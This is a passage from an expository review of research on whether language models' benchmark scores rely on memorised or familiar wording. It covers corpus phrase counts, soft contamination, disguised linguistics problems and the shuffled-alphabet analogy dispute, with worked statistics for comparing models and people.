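Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found larger gains, but their results do not isolate the effect of reasoning because the models also differ in age, size and training. The difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance, since Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed but missed 25 that the older model solved. The difference between the OpenAI models is much clearer, as o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved.

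On Malek and colleagues' puzzles, o3 came close to closing the gap between original and edited versions. It scored 87.6% on all 97 originals and 74.2% on the edited versions. On the 64 puzzles that they also rewrote in a new setting, it scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the edited versions. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which also reason at length, each fell by more than 25 points on the full set.

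Longer reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to return to the familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of the famous puzzle in which a pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual sequence.

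Extended reasoning still seems to bring only a modest benefit on simple questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, it raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 gained as much as 26.7 points in one category, on questions about what people mean in social situations, but extended reasoning lowered accuracy in several others. These figures are not a comparison of familiar riddles with altered ones, so we cannot tell from them whether the gap in Fascendini and colleagues' study would close for the same two models.

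In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than other language models, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions of the same problem.

The riddle study may contain some evidence about extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used it, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings. Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, so the two Gemini Pro models may have reasoned before answering. This could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47%, so extended reasoning alone would not account for the newer model's success.

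## Counting a benchmark's wording in the training corpus

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well a model had memorised a riddle by having it complete the text. That works for riddles because people copy them whole. Most benchmark questions are new texts that only contain familiar phrases, as the item about Tom contains a proverb, so a model cannot complete them from memory even if it knows the phrases well. But if the model's pretraining corpus is public, a researcher can count how often each question's wording occurs there and check whether the model does better on questions whose wording is more common.

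### How an index counts a phrase

Scanning a trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so researchers first build an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one that stores the corpus as a list of tokens and a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

Suppose the whole corpus is "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". It has 11 positions, one for each word. When these are sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each, the fifth starts with "in the bush" and the sixth with "in the hand". Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase such as "in the" next to each other, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram* reports an average of less than 20 milliseconds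 per count. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or nearly 10 terabytes for RedPajama.

Building an index also takes a lot of computing power. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) describes indexing the corpora of the OLMo models on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each.

Infini-gram matches tokens exactly, so a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space can count as different strings. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses Infini-gram to count the names of medical diagnoses, adds the counts for both forms. The tool can also count passages in which two terms occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, which could help a researcher look for a compound near its explanation.

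The index has to cover the model's own training data, so this research relies on models with public training data, such as OLMo and Pythia. These are much less capable than the leading models.

### The Instance Popularity Score

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested two OLMo and two Pythia models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four were grammar tests, in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. The other four, PIQA, COPA, LAMBADA and WinoGrande, require some knowledge of the world. In PIQA, the model chooses the better of two ways to achieve a practical goal. In COPA, it chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a story passage.

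To measure how familiar the wording of an item is, they calculated its Instance Popularity Score (IPS):

1. They split the item into every run of seven consecutive tokens.
2. They looked up how often each run occurs in the model's pretraining corpus.
3. They sorted the counts from the whole test into ten groups (deciles), and gave each run a popularity from 1 for the rarest group to 10 for the most common.
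4. They averaged the popularity of the item's runs.

As a formula, with *G*ₓ as the set of seven-token runs *g* in item *x*,

IPS(*x*) = (1/|*G*ₓ|) × Σ popularity(*g*)

For tasks with two options, they then calculated how much more popular the right option is than the wrong one:

[IPS(right) − IPS(wrong)] / IPS(right)

Suppose a question asks how to loosen a tight lid. The right option is "run the lid of the jar under hot water", and the wrong option replaces "hot water" with "dry sand". If each word is one token, each option has nine tokens and three runs. The popularities below are invented.

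| Run | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "run the lid of the jar under" | 6 | 6 |
| "the lid of the jar under hot" / "… dry" | 5 | 2 |
| "lid of the jar under hot water" / "… dry sand" | 7 | 1 |
| Average (IPS) | 6 | 3 |

The result is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. A negative result would mean that the wrong option has the more familiar wording.

Ruzzetti and colleagues split each test at the median of this measure, and all four models tended to do better on the half with the higher values. The gap reached 20% on PIQA but was small on the grammar tests, and there was no clear gap on WinoGrande. They conclude that models depend on familiar wording mainly for tasks that need world knowledge. They suggest that WinoGrande behaves like the grammar tests because working out what a pronoun refers to depends partly on grammar.

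But the IPS may vary too little on those tests to predict anything. If the runs were spread evenly over the ten groups, the average popularity would be 5.5. For the items that OLMo 7B got wrong when Ruzzetti and colleagues changed the wording, they report that the original wording averaged 5.3 on PIQA, 2.7 on WinoGrande and 1.4 on a test of agreement between words like "that" and "museum". Most runs in the agreement test must therefore be in the lowest group, presumably because they never occur in the corpus. One of its sentences, "Vanessa did explore that museum", is barely long enough to contain a single run. Splitting such a test at the median mostly separates items whose wording is equally unfamiliar.

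The gap on PIQA is also ambiguous. People often write about running a jar lid under hot water because it works. A model could have memorised the option's wording, or learned the fact from many texts that word it differently. Either would make it more accurate on items whose correct option is common in the corpus.

### Changing the corpus instead of the question

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, avoided some of these problems by keeping the tests the same and training new models on different corpora. They measured how well the words of a corpus match those of a test with

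UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*)

where *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus. This is the average surprisal of the test's words for a reader who knows only how common each word is in the corpus, so a lower value means a closer match.

Across four corpora and ten tests, models scored higher on a test when their training corpus matched it more closely. For example, C4 is older than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and is considered lower in quality, but it matched PIQA better, and models trained on it scored higher on PIQA.

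The researchers then selected the 20% of DCLM documents whose words best matched seven tests, including PIQA. They trained some models on 70 billion tokens from this selection and others on the same amount of randomly chosen DCLM text. In one comparison, the model trained on the selection averaged 4.1 percentage points higher on the seven tests than the model trained on random text, and scored about the same on four other tests. Leaked test items explain little of the gain, since 3.4 points remained after the researchers removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. Like the IPS, the measure did not predict scores on grammar tests.

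This is better evidence that the choice of training text partly determines a score than a correlation across items would be. But the measure ignores word order, so it cannot show whether a corpus contains a particular fixed expression. Documents that share PIQA's vocabulary are also likely to be about tools and housework, so they may have taught the models useful facts as well as familiar wording.

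### Familiar words and odd ones

Ruzzetti and colleagues also ran their synonym test, which replaces nouns and verbs, on all eight tasks. The table shows some of the results for OLMo 7B. The third column of figures gives the fall as a share of the original score, as they report it. Guessing would score 50% on all these tests, so the last column gives the fall as a share of the original score's margin above 50%.

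| Test | Original | With synonyms | Share of score lost | Share lost above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.0% | 65.0% | 24% | 57% |
| PIQA | 79.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 69.1% | 62.3% | 10% | 36% |
| Grammar: verbs and their objects | 82.1% | 70.1% | 15% | 37% |
| Grammar: subject and verb | 89.7% | 76.0% | 15% | 34% |
| Grammar: "that museum" | 94.7% | 83.1% | 12% | 26% |

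Ruzzetti and colleagues emphasise that the model's score fell less on WinoGrande and the grammar tests than on the others. This is true in both columns, but WinoGrande's percentage drop is small partly because the model's original score was not far above chance. After correcting for guessing, the model lost about a third of its score on WinoGrande and on most of the grammar tests, so those tests depend on wording too.

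To link the losses to familiarity, the researchers looked at items that a model got right with the original wording but wrong with synonyms. On PIQA, the average IPS of these items fell from 5.3 to 2.5 for OLMo 7B. But rare synonyms lower the IPS of nearly any item, so this fall would be evidence of an effect of familiarity only if it were larger than the fall for items the model still got right.

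The synonyms may also have made the sentences odd. For each noun and verb, a language model chose the dictionary sense that fitted the sentence, and a program picked a random word listed under that sense. "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault." In a grammar test, "explore that museum" became "search that museum", which means something else. The researchers told the model that checked the meanings to ignore unusual words, so its approval does not show that the sentences were natural.

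In LAMBADA, the program could also replace the answer itself. In a published example, the last word of the passage changed from "registration" to "enrollment". A model that predicted "registration" would be marked wrong, although that word fits just as well. OLMo 7B's fall from 70.8% to 54.0% on this test is therefore weak evidence of whether it understood the passages.

Replacing words with equally common synonyms would help to show whether a model's scores fall because familiar wording is gone or because the new wording is odd. Replacing "start" with "begin", for instance, would break up a familiar seven-token run without introducing a rare word. If the model's scores still fell and people's scores did not, the loss of familiar wording would be the more likely explanation.

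### Why tests of memorisation miss this

Ruzzetti and colleagues considered whether the models had simply memorised the test items. They used two standard kinds of test:

- An extraction test is a completion test that starts from the first half of an item. The researchers recorded whether the model reproduced the second half exactly and how probable it found that half.
- A membership test tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The researchers used the model's surprisal on the item, and the difference between that surprisal and the average for slightly reworded versions.

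They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these measures whether the model would answer an item correctly. It did about as well as always predicting "correct". Exact reproduction did not help, and the results suggest that the models reproduced essentially none of the items.

This is to be expected if familiar phrases help with items that are not in the corpus. The tests check for memory of a whole item, and a model that has often read "under hot water" will not be able to reproduce a PIQA question that contains the phrase.

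Ruzzetti and colleagues go further and conclude that the memorisation measures give no clues about performance, which is too strong. When they split PIQA at the median extraction probability, one model scored 82.9% on one half and 75.5% on the other, a smaller gap than the largest one for the IPS. The classifier could easily miss such a gap because the models answered most items correctly, so "correct" was nearly always the safest prediction.

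### The same question in different words

Counting phrases can also miss training texts that are equivalent to a test question but share almost no wording with it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, calls such texts semantic duplicates. It counts a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test item.

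One task in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere. The training corpus of Olmo 3 contains a C function called "VolSphere" that uses the same formula but has no sentence in common with the question.

To find such pairs, the researchers took 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each passage and each test item into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers then took the most similar passages for each item, and a language model judged which were duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs.

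The second step is necessary because embeddings reflect shared words as well as meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something else. Even models trained to measure similarity of meaning often placed the sentence with the different meaning closer to the original, especially when only a property or a relation had changed. An embedding search can therefore return sentences with similar wording but different meanings, and it may also miss duplicates that use very different words.

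Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample and the judge missed some duplicates. However, false matches raise the figures. In a check on MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. With 100 candidates for an item and independent errors, it would wrongly accept at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). But the stronger model should have removed many of these errors, and MBPP's tasks are so simple that finding an equivalent for all of them is plausible.

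Standard filters would have removed few of the duplicates. A search for shared 50-character strings caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems shared only their method of solution, so filters had little matching text to detect.

### What training on duplicates does

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in a test, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves in the original wording. Besides MBPP, they used the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries told as long stories.

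| Test | Extra training | Before | Duplicated half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Same plot, new story | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | New solutions in Python | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

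On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on stories whose duplicates it had never seen, so it was not recalling answers to particular items. Its score on another set of detective stories did not change, and the researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation. But it scored close to chance on that other set, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. MBPP duplicates with new solutions also raised its score on a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

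The researchers also trained the model on the corpus passages most similar to MuSR that were not duplicates, and this barely changed its score. They infer that the score depends on duplication rather than similarity of topic. But their search had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in the corpus, so these passages could not teach the model how such stories work. A better control would be new MuSR stories whose plots match no test item. If those raised the score as much as the duplicates did, the benefit would come from practice with the format.

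A further experiment used the rate of duplication found in the corpus, about 4 in 10,000 training examples for each item. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half of MuSR than they did after training without duplicates. But the training data included duplicates of all 125 items in the other half, so duplicates made up 5% of the examples. Ordinary training data would be unlikely to contain such a high proportion of problems from a single benchmark.

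Unlike recall of a fixed expression, soft contamination can still help a model after a tester has reworded the item.

### Measuring novelty without the corpus

A tester cannot count phrases or search for duplicates in a model's training data if that data is secret. As a rough substitute, the tester could measure a phrase's surprisal under an open model, since a high value might indicate that the phrase is new.

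Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested this idea on 15,155 words used metaphorically in English texts. Crowd workers had rated how novel each metaphor was. The researchers calculated each word's surprisal in eight Pythia models of different sizes and looked up its frequency in general English and in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

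The word's rarity predicted the novelty ratings better than surprisal did. Its rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.66 for general English and 0.63 for the Pile. The table shows the corresponding figures for surprisal.

| Pythia model | Surprisal and rated novelty | Surprisal and rarity in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, after 128 training steps | 0.62 | 0.95 |
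| Smallest, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Largest, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Surprisal matched human ratings of novelty best very early in training, when models had learned little more than how common each word is. As models learned to use context, their surprisal tracked word frequency less closely and matched the ratings less well. A tester who chose the model whose surprisal best matched the ratings would mostly be measuring how rare the words are.

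The ratings may partly explain surprisal's limited performance. The dataset labels the metaphor in "Struggled with it a little" as novel, although the phrase is ordinary English. Raters may also have mistaken uncommon words for novel metaphors. Momen and Zarrieß call for ratings based on a clearer definition of novelty, and surprisal might do better with those.

Testers can't rely on word frequency to find novel combinations, because these can consist entirely of common words. Examples are "chocolate crocodile" and "The arrested water shone and danced", a metaphor from the dataset. A score like the one Misra and Mahowald used corrects for how common the words are, which removes the effect of rare words. But a phrase can still score low because it is ungrammatical or makes no sense, rather than because it is new.

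Public sources can replace an undisclosed training corpus for counting single words and names. Momen and Zarrieß got almost the same correlation with novelty from the first 2 million tokens of Pythia's training data as from all 300 billion. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, the Wikipedia popularity of people, places and other named things correlated at 0.76 on average with how often they occur in OLMo's training data. Longer phrases are much rarer, so their counts depend far more on which texts a corpus includes.

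## Testing whether a score carries over to novel combinations

A corpus count can show that an item's wording was familiar to a model, but not that the model needed it. The cases so far suggest six steps for finding out:

1. Mark the phrase on which each item turns, meaning the shortest piece of wording that would give the answer to a solver who had memorised it.
2. Measure how familiar that phrase is to the model, with a corpus count or a completion test.
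3. Write novel items that match the familiar ones in word frequency, plausibility and length.
4. Test people on both sets.
5. Compare the model's fall between the two sets with the human fall.
6. Record which wrong answers the model gives, as well as how many.

The tester should mark familiar phrases in the test items before seeing any of the model's answers. Otherwise, the tester could easily find one in every item the model got right.

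### Matching the new items to the old

The item about Tom uses the proverb "every cloud has a silver lining". The tester can replace the proverb without changing the story, question or options. "Even a burnt field grows mushrooms" has the same number of words, but "mushrooms" is probably rarer than "silver". "Every flood leaves a little gold" uses more common words, but its structure is so similar to the proverb's that a model might recognise the original.

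A new saying will seldom match a familiar one in every respect. It is easier to write many more new sayings than the test needs, have people rate how well each fits its story, and keep a set whose average ratings match those of the familiar sayings.

People need to take the test too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers changed one word in everyday cause-and-effect problems so that the right answer changed too. People made much the same errors as 46 open models. A tester who had tried only the models might have blamed all of these errors on recall.

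The human scores are a fair measure of added difficulty only if people have not also memorised the familiar phrases. Most English speakers know the proverb about the silver lining, so their scores may also fall when it is replaced. Subtracting that fall from the model's would understate how much the model relied on recall. Hu and colleagues avoided this by choosing old Chinese sayings that few people knew but models had probably memorised.

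### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 familiar items and 100 novel ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Solver | Familiar items | Novel items | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 78% | 14 | 4 to 24 |
| People | 90% | 88% | 2 | −7 to 11 |
| Model's gap minus people's gap | | | 12 | −1 to 25 |

The intervals show how much the results could vary by chance. If a solver gets a share *p*₁ of the familiar items right and a share *p*₂ of the novel ones, with *n* items in each group, the standard error of the gap is

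SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. For the model, SE is 0.050, or 5.0 points, which gives an interval of about 4 to 24. For people it is 4.4 points. This treats each human score as 100 separate answers.

The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is √(5.0² + 4.4²), or about 6.6 points. The interval for the excess of 12 points therefore runs from about −1 to 25.

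The interval for the model's gap excludes zero, so the model did worse on the novel items. But the interval for the excess includes zero, so this test cannot show that the model's score drops more than people's scores do. Only the last row compares the two gaps, so we can't conclude that they differ just because the model's gap is statistically significant and the human gap is not.

With 240 items in each group and the same percentages, the interval for the excess would be about 4 to 20. The tester could also narrow the interval by pairing each novel item with a familiar one that differs only in the phrase, and comparing results within each pair.

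### Why finding no difference does not show equality

The test with 100 items per group would miss a true excess of 12 points more than half the time. A tester who found no significant excess would therefore learn little, because a model that relied heavily on recall could easily produce the same result.

To show that two gaps are nearly equal, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that limit. With a limit of 5 points either way, the example would need nearly 700 items per group, even if the observed excess were zero.

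Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and 240 people which of two stories better matched the causal structure of a third. They then paraphrased the correct story to remove its superficial similarities to the third. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%.

The model's score falls about 5 points more, but there were only 18 sets of stories, and GPT-4 was given each set twice, with the options in both orders. By the method above, the interval for this difference runs from about −14 to 24 points. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to settle the question. When de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated an earlier story experiment with another model, they added stories to get enough statistical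 power.

### What the wrong answers add

A wrong answer can show that the model is relying on recall, as "fire" did in an altered riddle. To detect this, the tester can include a wrong option that fits a well-known phrase similar to the new one.

Comparing models' errors with people's is useful here too. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorts errors into types, such as choosing the wrong attribute or applying only part of a rule, and found that language models and people made a similar mix. A model can therefore make many errors on a new problem without any of them indicating recall.

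Right answers also need checking, because a solver can reach them by a rule the tester did not intend. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) examines the rules that models state alongside their answers to abstract puzzles. The analysis suggests that accuracy alone may overestimate abstract reasoning when the puzzles are given as text. It may underestimate abstract reasoning when they are given as images, because models often found the right rule but failed to apply it.

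### Disguising a problem instead of replacing it

Writing matched items is slow, and the new items may differ from the old ones in unnoticed ways. Another method is to keep the problem and disguise its wording. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the language's rules from these examples and uses the rules to answer new questions. Solvers don't need to know the language beforehand, but a model that already knows Welsh can translate the Welsh sentences without working out any rules.

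To remove this advantage, the researchers replaced letters, and combinations such as "th", with others throughout a problem. They also removed the name of the language and other clues to its identity.

Replacing letters at random would have made some problems unsolvable. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so *tuz* ("salt") becomes *tuzsuz* ("without salt"). A disguise that separated *o* from *u* would destroy the pattern the solver has to find. The researchers therefore wrote a set of rules for each problem. In the Turkish one, a pair of vowels may swap with another pair, but each pair has to stay together. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

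The test has 6,995 questions, made up of the original problems and up to six disguised versions of each. Only exact matches count as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised ones, 0.48.

Two checks suggest that models had been using prior knowledge of the languages. In the first, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. Excluding questions with easily guessed answers, GPT-4o still answered 7% of the original questions correctly, but only 1% of the disguised ones. Its correct answers included a Welsh translation of "A doctor went to Wales".

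In the second, they tested four models on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 25% to 15% and GPT-4o's from 16% to 9%. The models could not have memorised the solutions to these problems, so leaked answers do not explain the whole effect.

The disguise removes more than fixed expressions. A model that knows Turkish grammar can apply it to a sentence nobody has written before, which is not recall in the sense used here. A fall in the score shows that the model was relying on knowledge of the language, which could have been grammar, vocabulary or memorised sentences.

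### Does the disguise make the problem harder?

One objection is that strange spelling may slow down any solver, even one who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this with 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person spent 30 to 45 minutes on one of six easy problems, with half given the original version and half a disguised one. None of them should have known the languages, so any drop in scores on the disguised version measures the added difficulty.

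People scored 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. After adjusting for which problem each person received, the estimated drop was 5.8 points (95% interval about 0 to 12, *p* = 0.059). The models' scores fell by 12.8 points on the same problems, from 27.8% to 15.0%.

As in the invented example, models' scores fell about twice as much as people's, or more, but the human figure is uncertain. The results also vary between problems. People did slightly better on the disguised version of the Warlpiri problem, while models lost 19 points. On the Kabyle problem, people lost 16 points and models only 4. Models lost more than people on four of the six problems.

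Low scores also make the comparison harder. Random answers would earn about 9%, so neither group's score could fall far before reaching chance. People lost a little under half of their margin above guessing, and models lost about 70% of theirs.

Elsewhere, Khouja and colleagues report that models' scores on these six problems fell by less, 8.6 points on average, perhaps because this average covers different models. Reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points, the same as people's, so added difficulty could account for all of the reasoning models' loss on these problems.

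To stop people cheating, the researchers had chosen languages that Google Translate mostly does not cover. Models have probably learned little of these languages either, so changing the spelling could not remove much useful knowledge. In the full test, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems. Among the harder problems, the fall was generally larger for languages with more speakers. Strange spelling should make problems harder in any language, so this pattern is better evidence of lost knowledge than the average fall.

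The disguise could also hurt a model by changing how it splits words into tokens. To check this, Khouja and colleagues forced one model, Aya 23 35B, to read the foreign words one character at a time. Its scores did not improve, and they conclude that tokens alone do not explain the fall. This is less certain than they suggest, because most of the gap between the original and disguised problems disappeared. With normal tokens, the model scored 8.7% on the originals and 5.0% on the disguised problems. With a dash between all the characters, it scored 5.1% and 4.5%. Separating the characters may have made the familiar words unrecognisable, or the gap may have depended partly on tokens, but the scores are too low to tell which.

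A similar method works for facts. *SynthWorlds* describes two sets of texts with the same structure of connections, one about the real world and one about an invented world where a model's factual knowledge is useless.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

A dispute over letter-string analogies also centres on disguise. In one of these puzzles, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy about new problems.

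The puzzles appear on many web pages, and the alphabet is itself a fixed expression, since its letters nearly always appear in the same order. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r q". In this alphabet, "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", so "t n j r" should change to "t n j q".

Hodel and West also changed some puzzles so that the letters advance two places at a time. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as before. Hodel and West attribute GPT-3's earlier success to similar puzzles in its training data.

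Lewis and Mitchell shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet in some puzzles and replaced the letters with symbols in others. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when the alphabet was changed, especially with symbols. On more complex puzzles, people also did badly and this contrast was weaker.

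Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave short puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models. The table shows the results for the people and three of the models.

| Solver | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
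| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

The human scores make it unlikely that the new alphabets were harder in general, but they do not show why they were harder for the models.

### The reply: a failure to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require counting as well as analogy. To see how "k" relates to "w", a model has to locate both in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of puzzle but let it write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to find each letter's position, and it did about as well as people.

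The published version, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds a control in which they told the version of GPT-4 that could run code not to do so. It scored 22.5%, close to the 21.7% that GPT-4 scored without code, so the improvement came from the code. GPT-4 could name the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

The claim that GPT-4 matched people rests on finding no significant difference between them (*P* = 0.50 in the first version and 0.92 in the second). Neither figure is the probability that GPT-4 and people are equally good. In the first version, GPT-4 attempted only 120 puzzles with code, and a score of 60% on 120 puzzles would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The result shows that code helped GPT-4 a great deal, but GPT-4 could still have been somewhat better or worse than people.

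Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles don't require counting, only an understanding of what "next" and "previous" mean in a given list. GPT-4 seemed to have this understanding, since it named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. But a solver has to recognise that "w" comes one place after "k" in the list, and then find the letter one place after "r". Lewis and Mitchell tested the second step, and the failure that Webb and colleagues found concerns the first, so the two results are compatible.

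Besides counting, the code turns "x y l k" and "x y l w" into 1 2 3 4 and 1 2 3 5, and number sequences are common in training text. GPT-4 may therefore have solved a familiar puzzle instead of an unfamiliar one. Webb and colleagues accept this description but point out that people also solve new problems by converting them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 selected the conversion itself.

### Evidence on each side

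Some of the critics' own results support the counting explanation, because unfamiliar symbols did little harm when their order didn't matter. GPT-3 kept its accuracy in the shuffled alphabet when it only had to remove a repeated letter, which does not depend on the order of the alphabet. The models that Stevenson and colleagues tested could repeat letters or symbols in every alphabet, but had trouble finding the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. Lewis and Mitchell also replaced the digits in number puzzles with symbols, leaving out the puzzles that depended on numerical order. GPT-4 scored 79% with symbols and 81% with digits.

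Models can also struggle with order in the usual alphabet. In tests from *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model saw two examples in which the first of three letters moved back one place in the alphabet. It then copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

Difficulty with counting or naming neighbouring items does not explain other results. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three of Stevenson and colleagues' lists, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the number puzzles from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's score dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Moving the blank adds no counting, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in a simple puzzle.

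Some of the models' errors are more direct evidence of recall. Lewis and Mitchell report that GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the shuffled one. A model that did this would change "t n j r" to "t n j s", because "s" normally follows "r". However, Lewis and Mitchell grouped these errors with other misapplied rules. The whole group made up about a third of each model's errors, so it is unclear how common the ordinary-alphabet errors were.

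### What would decide it

The shuffled alphabet changes two things at once, because the order is unfamiliar and the model has to search for each letter's place in it. A better test would vary them separately:

- The tester could keep the shuffled alphabet but list every letter with the one that follows it, such as "after r comes q". If counting was the obstacle, accuracy should recover. If the model depended on familiar sequences, it should stay low.
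- The tester could keep the usual alphabet but make the letters move seven places. The explanation by counting predicts that the model will fail here too, although it knows the alphabet perfectly.
- In both versions, the tester could count the answers that would be right under the usual order. Recall predicts more of these than of other answers that are wrong by one letter.

People would have to take every version, and each version would need enough puzzles to detect any difference large enough to matter. For small models, researchers could also control the training text, as Misra and Mahowald did for sentence patterns.

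Evidence from inside a model could also help. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes components that turn words into abstract variables, find the pattern among the variables, and turn the result back into a word. If the same components were at work with both alphabets, it would be hard to argue that the model only recalls familiar sequences. The model could still answer incorrectly if it picked the wrong letter at the last step.

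Even all these tests together would not settle the whole dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the puzzles should measure. Lewis and Mitchell count understanding "next" in an unfamiliar order as part of the reasoning they want to test. Webb and colleagues consider finding a letter's position a separate skill, and think lacking it can lower a score much as poor eyesight would in a written exam. The same low score can support either view unless the tester states beforehand which skills count as part of the ability.
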